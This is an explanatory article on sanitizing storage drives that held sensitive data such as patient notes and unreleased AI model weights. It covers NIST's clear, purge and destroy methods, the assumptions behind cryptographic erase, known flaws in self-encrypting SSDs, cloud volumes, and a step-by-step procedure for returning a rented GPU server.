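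Destroying a drive is often the simplest and cheapest option if nobody will reuse it. Otherwise, the organisation needs an erasure method that leaves the drive working.

Whether an organisation still controls a drive depends partly on its contracts. A drive held by a repair company counts as under the organisation's control if the contract protects the confidentiality of the data. A drive exchanged under warranty doesn't count, because it won't come back. A customer also gives up control of leased equipment by returning it.

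The developer of the hospital model might apply these rules as follows:

| Drive | Reasonable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Held published weights, moves to another team | Clear | Disclosure would do no harm, but other files may have been on the drive |
| Held patient notes, stays in the same locked room | Clear, if the owner accepts the risk | Nobody outside the organisation will handle the chips |
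| Held patient notes, goes on sale | Purge | The buyer can take the drive apart |
| Held unreleased weights, goes back to a lessor | Purge, or destroy if the purge fails | The contents are highly sensitive and the drive leaves the developer's control |
| Held unreleased weights and no longer works | Destroy | A broken drive may not carry out an erase command |

For moderately confidential data such as the patient notes, Chandramouli and Hibbard let owners choose the clear method if they accept that someone with time and skill might recover some of it. The risk also depends on how long the data stays sensitive, since a patient's diagnosis can do harm for decades, while a model may be obsolete in three years.

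Afterwards, the person who erased the drive should fill in a certificate that records its serial number, the method, the technique, the tool and how somebody checked the result. The draft requires a check for errors, but not a search for leftover data unless the organisation asks for one. It also distinguishes between whether the command finished successfully and whether it was the right command for the drive and its data. For example, an overwrite program can finish without error on an SSD and still leave data in the spare area.

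According to NIST's notice announcing the final version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the new edition focuses on running an organisation-wide erasure programme and leaves most technical details to IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or another standard the organisation has approved. This should keep the guidance current for longer, but a small developer who wants to erase a particular drive now needs a second document.

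### Destroying the key instead of the data

Overwriting takes longer as drives get larger. Cryptographic erase avoids this by destroying the key to encrypted data and leaving the data in place. It usually takes less than a second, whatever the size of the drive. It also works on data the owner can't reach, such as old pages in the spare area, retired blocks and backups in another building, as long as the same key protects them.

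The argument that destroying the key destroys the data has four premises:

1. The data was encrypted before anyone wrote it to the drive.
2. Every copy of the key is gone.
3. Nobody can decrypt the data without the key.
4. The device does what its maker claims.

If all four are true, it doesn't matter how many encrypted copies still exist, but if any one is false, somebody may be able to read all of the data.

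#### Encrypted from the start

Developers often turn on encryption after they have started using a server. Encrypting an existing file writes a new, encrypted copy, but the flash storage may keep the old pages that hold the readable copy. Destroying the encryption key, known as cryptographic erase, leaves those pages readable. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore rule out this method if someone stored sensitive data on the device and didn't erase it before turning on encryption. They also rule it out if nobody knows whether this happened, which is likely with a second-hand server that has no records.

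Drives that ship with encryption already on avoid this problem for most of their contents, but a maker may leave some areas unencrypted. The draft offers drive makers an example statement describing a drive that doesn't encrypt its own logs and keeps them after the erase. Such logs are unlikely to contain weights, but the owner should know what they do contain.

#### Every copy of the key

With envelope encryption, the developer can destroy one wrapping key and make thousands of data keys useless at once. But any server that has unwrapped a data key may still have it in memory, or in a swap file or crash dump on an unencrypted part of its drive. Anyone with a backup of the wrapping key could also unwrap the data keys again. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against trusting cryptographic erase when someone has backed up the key or deposited it elsewhere, unless the organisation is very confident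 about where those copies went.

This conflicts with the need to keep a spare copy in case the first is lost. Many cloud key services also wait several days before deleting a key, so a customer can reverse a mistake. During that time, the data can still be recovered. A developer can reduce the conflict by using a separate wrapping key for each rented server. The original weights stay available under another key, so the developer can replace a server's copy and has no reason to back up that copy's key.

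Large drives may also need several keys because of the new XTS limits. At the recommended maximum of 1 TiB per key, a 3.84 TB drive would need four keys. An erase command that changed only one of them would leave about three quarters of the drive recoverable. The draft tells owners to ask the maker whether one command changes all the keys.

#### A strong enough cipher

An attacker without the key must either find a weakness in the cipher or guess the key. BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, reports that the final NIST text calls for at least 128 bits of security. AES meets this if the drive's key was generated at random.

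A weak random number generator could ruin the protection without any visible sign. If a faulty drive picked its "256-bit" key from only 2⁴⁰ possibilities, a computer testing a billion keys per second could try them all in about 18 minutes. Under the draft, owners therefore ask how the drive generates its keys and who has checked the method.

Cryptographic erase also leaves the encrypted data in place, where someone could copy it and perhaps decrypt it years later. For long-lived secrets such as patient notes, developers should also erase the blocks if they can.

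### When the drive doesn't do what it claims

The best evidence against the fourth premise comes from Meijer and van Gastel, who studied the firmware of several self-encrypting SSDs made by three manufacturers between 2014 and 2018. Those manufacturers accounted for roughly 60% of the SSDs sold in that period. On many of the models, someone with the switched-off drive could recover all the data without the password.

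Such a drive encrypts everything with a data key and is supposed to need the user's password to access that key. The researchers explain that the firmware of a badly designed drive may derive nothing from the password and only check that it is correct before using a key that was already available. An attacker who changes the firmware can skip the check.

The fault also affected people who thought they were using software encryption. At the time, Microsoft's BitLocker by default used a drive's built-in encryption instead of its own if the drive supported it. Anyone who turned on BitLocker on a faulty model was therefore relying on encryption that an attacker could bypass.

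These results don't show that cryptographic erase failed on the same drives. The attacks recover data while the key is still on the drive, whereas an erase is supposed to remove the key. A drive with a useless password check could still destroy its key properly. But some of the possible flaws that Meijer and van Gastel describe would affect the erase directly:

- Wear levelling can apply to keys too. A drive might first store its data key unprotected and replace it with an encrypted version when the user sets a password. The replacement may go to a different page and leave the unprotected key on the old one.
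- Some drives may save the contents of their working memory to flash before they go to sleep. If that saved state includes the key and the drive doesn't erase it on waking, a copy of the key remains.
- A drive may use one data key for several sections that are supposed to have their own. It then can't destroy the key to one section without making the others unreadable.

A drive's error reporting can also mislead. In the draft's example statement, a drive that finds a defect where it stored a key tries to overwrite that location, continues, and reports success if the rest of the operation worked. The wording doesn't make clear what happens if the overwrite fails. A developer who saw only "success" might not know that part of an old key could remain on the drive.

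Manufacturers responded to the 2018 disclosure with firmware updates for models they still supported. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, collected their statements in 2019. Samsung recommended updating its portable drives, and Seagate stated that its enterprise and Opal drives had certified protection against these threats. The study is therefore weak evidence about the drives in a server bought this year, but better evidence that outsiders couldn't tell a sound drive from a faulty one. They couldn't tell because all the drives had advertised strong encryption and the usual compliance tests didn't examine how the drives protected their keys.

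Nobody can tell by inspecting a drive after a cryptographic erase whether the key is gone or still hidden in a retired block, because the chips contain what looks like random data either way. Wei and colleagues point to a combined method in which the drive destroys the key and then erases every block. Destroying the key protects the data within a second. Erasing the blocks removes the encrypted data, and someone can check this by reading the chips. The NIST draft likewise allows cryptographic erase as an addition to other methods. Using software encryption on top of the drive's own gives similar protection, because the data stays unreadable if only one of the two fails.

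Another approach is to keep keys off the drive. Suhler describes Key Per I/O, a feature that lets a drive encrypt each write with a different key. The keys come from a separate key management system, and the drive does not retain them when it loses power. The hospital could give each patient's files their own key and destroy that key when the patient asks for deletion. This largely removes the need to trust the drive's key storage, but the hospital still has to show that no other copy of the key exists.

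### Cloud volumes and shared drives

A rented cloud volume looks like a drive to the customer but is only a range of addresses. The provider may spread its contents over many physical drives, keep several copies, and move them when a machine fails. The customer can't find these drives, send them an erase command or physically destroy them. The customer can overwrite the volume, but the new data may go to different physical locations, and any snapshot of the volume keeps the old version.

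For this kind of storage, Chandramouli and Hibbard conclude that cryptographic erase may be the only workable form of purge, and they advise customers to find out their options before storing anything sensitive. With cryptographic erase, whoever holds the wrapping key also controls erasure. A customer who holds that key externally can therefore purge the data without the provider's help, except that the provider must delete any data keys it has already received.

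When several customers share a drive and one leaves, the provider can't purge the whole drive without erasing the others' data. The NIST draft allows the provider to erase only the departing customer's part if the drive stays in the provider's building, the next customer can use only ordinary commands, and the provider trusts the drive's mechanism for partial erasure. It recommends erasing the whole device whenever possible, because data may have spread to areas that a partial erase doesn't reach.

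NVMe drives can divide their space into namespaces, which different virtual machines can use as if they were separate drives. In 2024, Suhler described work on a command to erase one namespace while the others stay in use. Destroying the namespace's own encryption key works even if the drive mixes that namespace's flash pages with those of other customers. Erasing flash blocks wouldn't work in that case, since one block could contain data from several customers.

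A provider can protect one customer's data from the next customer much more simply, by returning zeros for every address the new customer hasn't written to yet, whatever the physical drives still contain. This stops the new customer from reading old data through the volume, but it doesn't protect against a provider's employee or someone who gets the drive after the provider throws it away. A customer who asks whether a provider "wipes" its volumes should therefore ask separately what the next customer can read, what happens to the old data on the physical drives, and what happens when those drives leave the building.

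Providers don't yet have a common standard for answering these questions. According to Chandramouli and colleagues, IEEE was still developing its guidance for cloud and virtual storage in January 2026.

### Returning a rented server

Suppose a laboratory rents a whole server with eight GPUs and eight 3.84 TB SSDs, about 30 TB of flash. For three months, it uses the server to run the 0.5 TB four-bit copy of its unreleased trillion-parameter model. It then returns the server, which the provider will rent to someone else.

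A purge is the appropriate method because the weights have the highest confidentiality rating, the next tenant will use the drives, and the laboratory will no longer control them. Clearing would be too weak, and the laboratory can't destroy drives it doesn't own unless the contract lets it buy them.

How well the purge works depends mainly on what the laboratory did on the first day. A careful laboratory would proceed like this:

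1. Before copying any weights to the server, it encrypts all eight drives with software, including the parts for swap, temporary files, crash dumps and containers. It uses a wrapping key that it created for this server alone and keeps in its own key service.
2. If a drive fails during the rental, the provider replaces it and may send the broken one to the manufacturer. No erase command may work on that drive, but it contains only encrypted data, and its key is elsewhere.
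3. At the end, the laboratory stops the model, checks its registry for snapshots and other copies under the same key, and shuts the server down so that the keys disappear from main memory.
4. It destroys the wrapping key, any backups of it and any unwrapped data keys. Its other servers continue to work because they use different keys.
5. Somebody starts the server from a clean system and sends each drive its own command to destroy its internal keys, followed by a command to erase all blocks. With a whole server, the laboratory may be able to do this itself. With a virtual machine, the provider has to.
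6. The provider runs its cleanup software and gives the laboratory a certificate with the serial number of each drive, including any that it replaced.

After step 4, the laboratory no longer depends on the provider or the drive makers to keep the weights secret. The last two steps protect against mistakes in the first four, such as leaving a container folder unencrypted.

Suppose the laboratory copied the weights first and encrypted the drives a week later. Destroying the wrapping key would not erase any unencrypted pages left from the first week. The laboratory could overwrite all eight drives at once, which would take about 32 minutes at 2 GB per second each. But if these drives had as much spare flash as those in the 2011 study, the overwrite could miss between 1.8 and 7.7 TB, enough for three to fifteen copies of the file. A whole copy is unlikely to survive there because the controller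 constantly reuses spare blocks, but the laboratory could not check this through the drives' normal interface.

Erasure would then depend on the drives' own erase commands. If the server's SSDs have encrypted everything internally since they left the factory, destroying their keys should also make the pages from the first week unreadable. Erasing all blocks afterwards protects against a fault in that encryption. If a drive reports an error, or the provider won't say which commands it used, the safest choice is to pay for the drives and have them destroyed. Eight SSDs cost very little compared with the training run that produced the weights, so a laboratory should get the right to buy them written into the contract before the rental begins.
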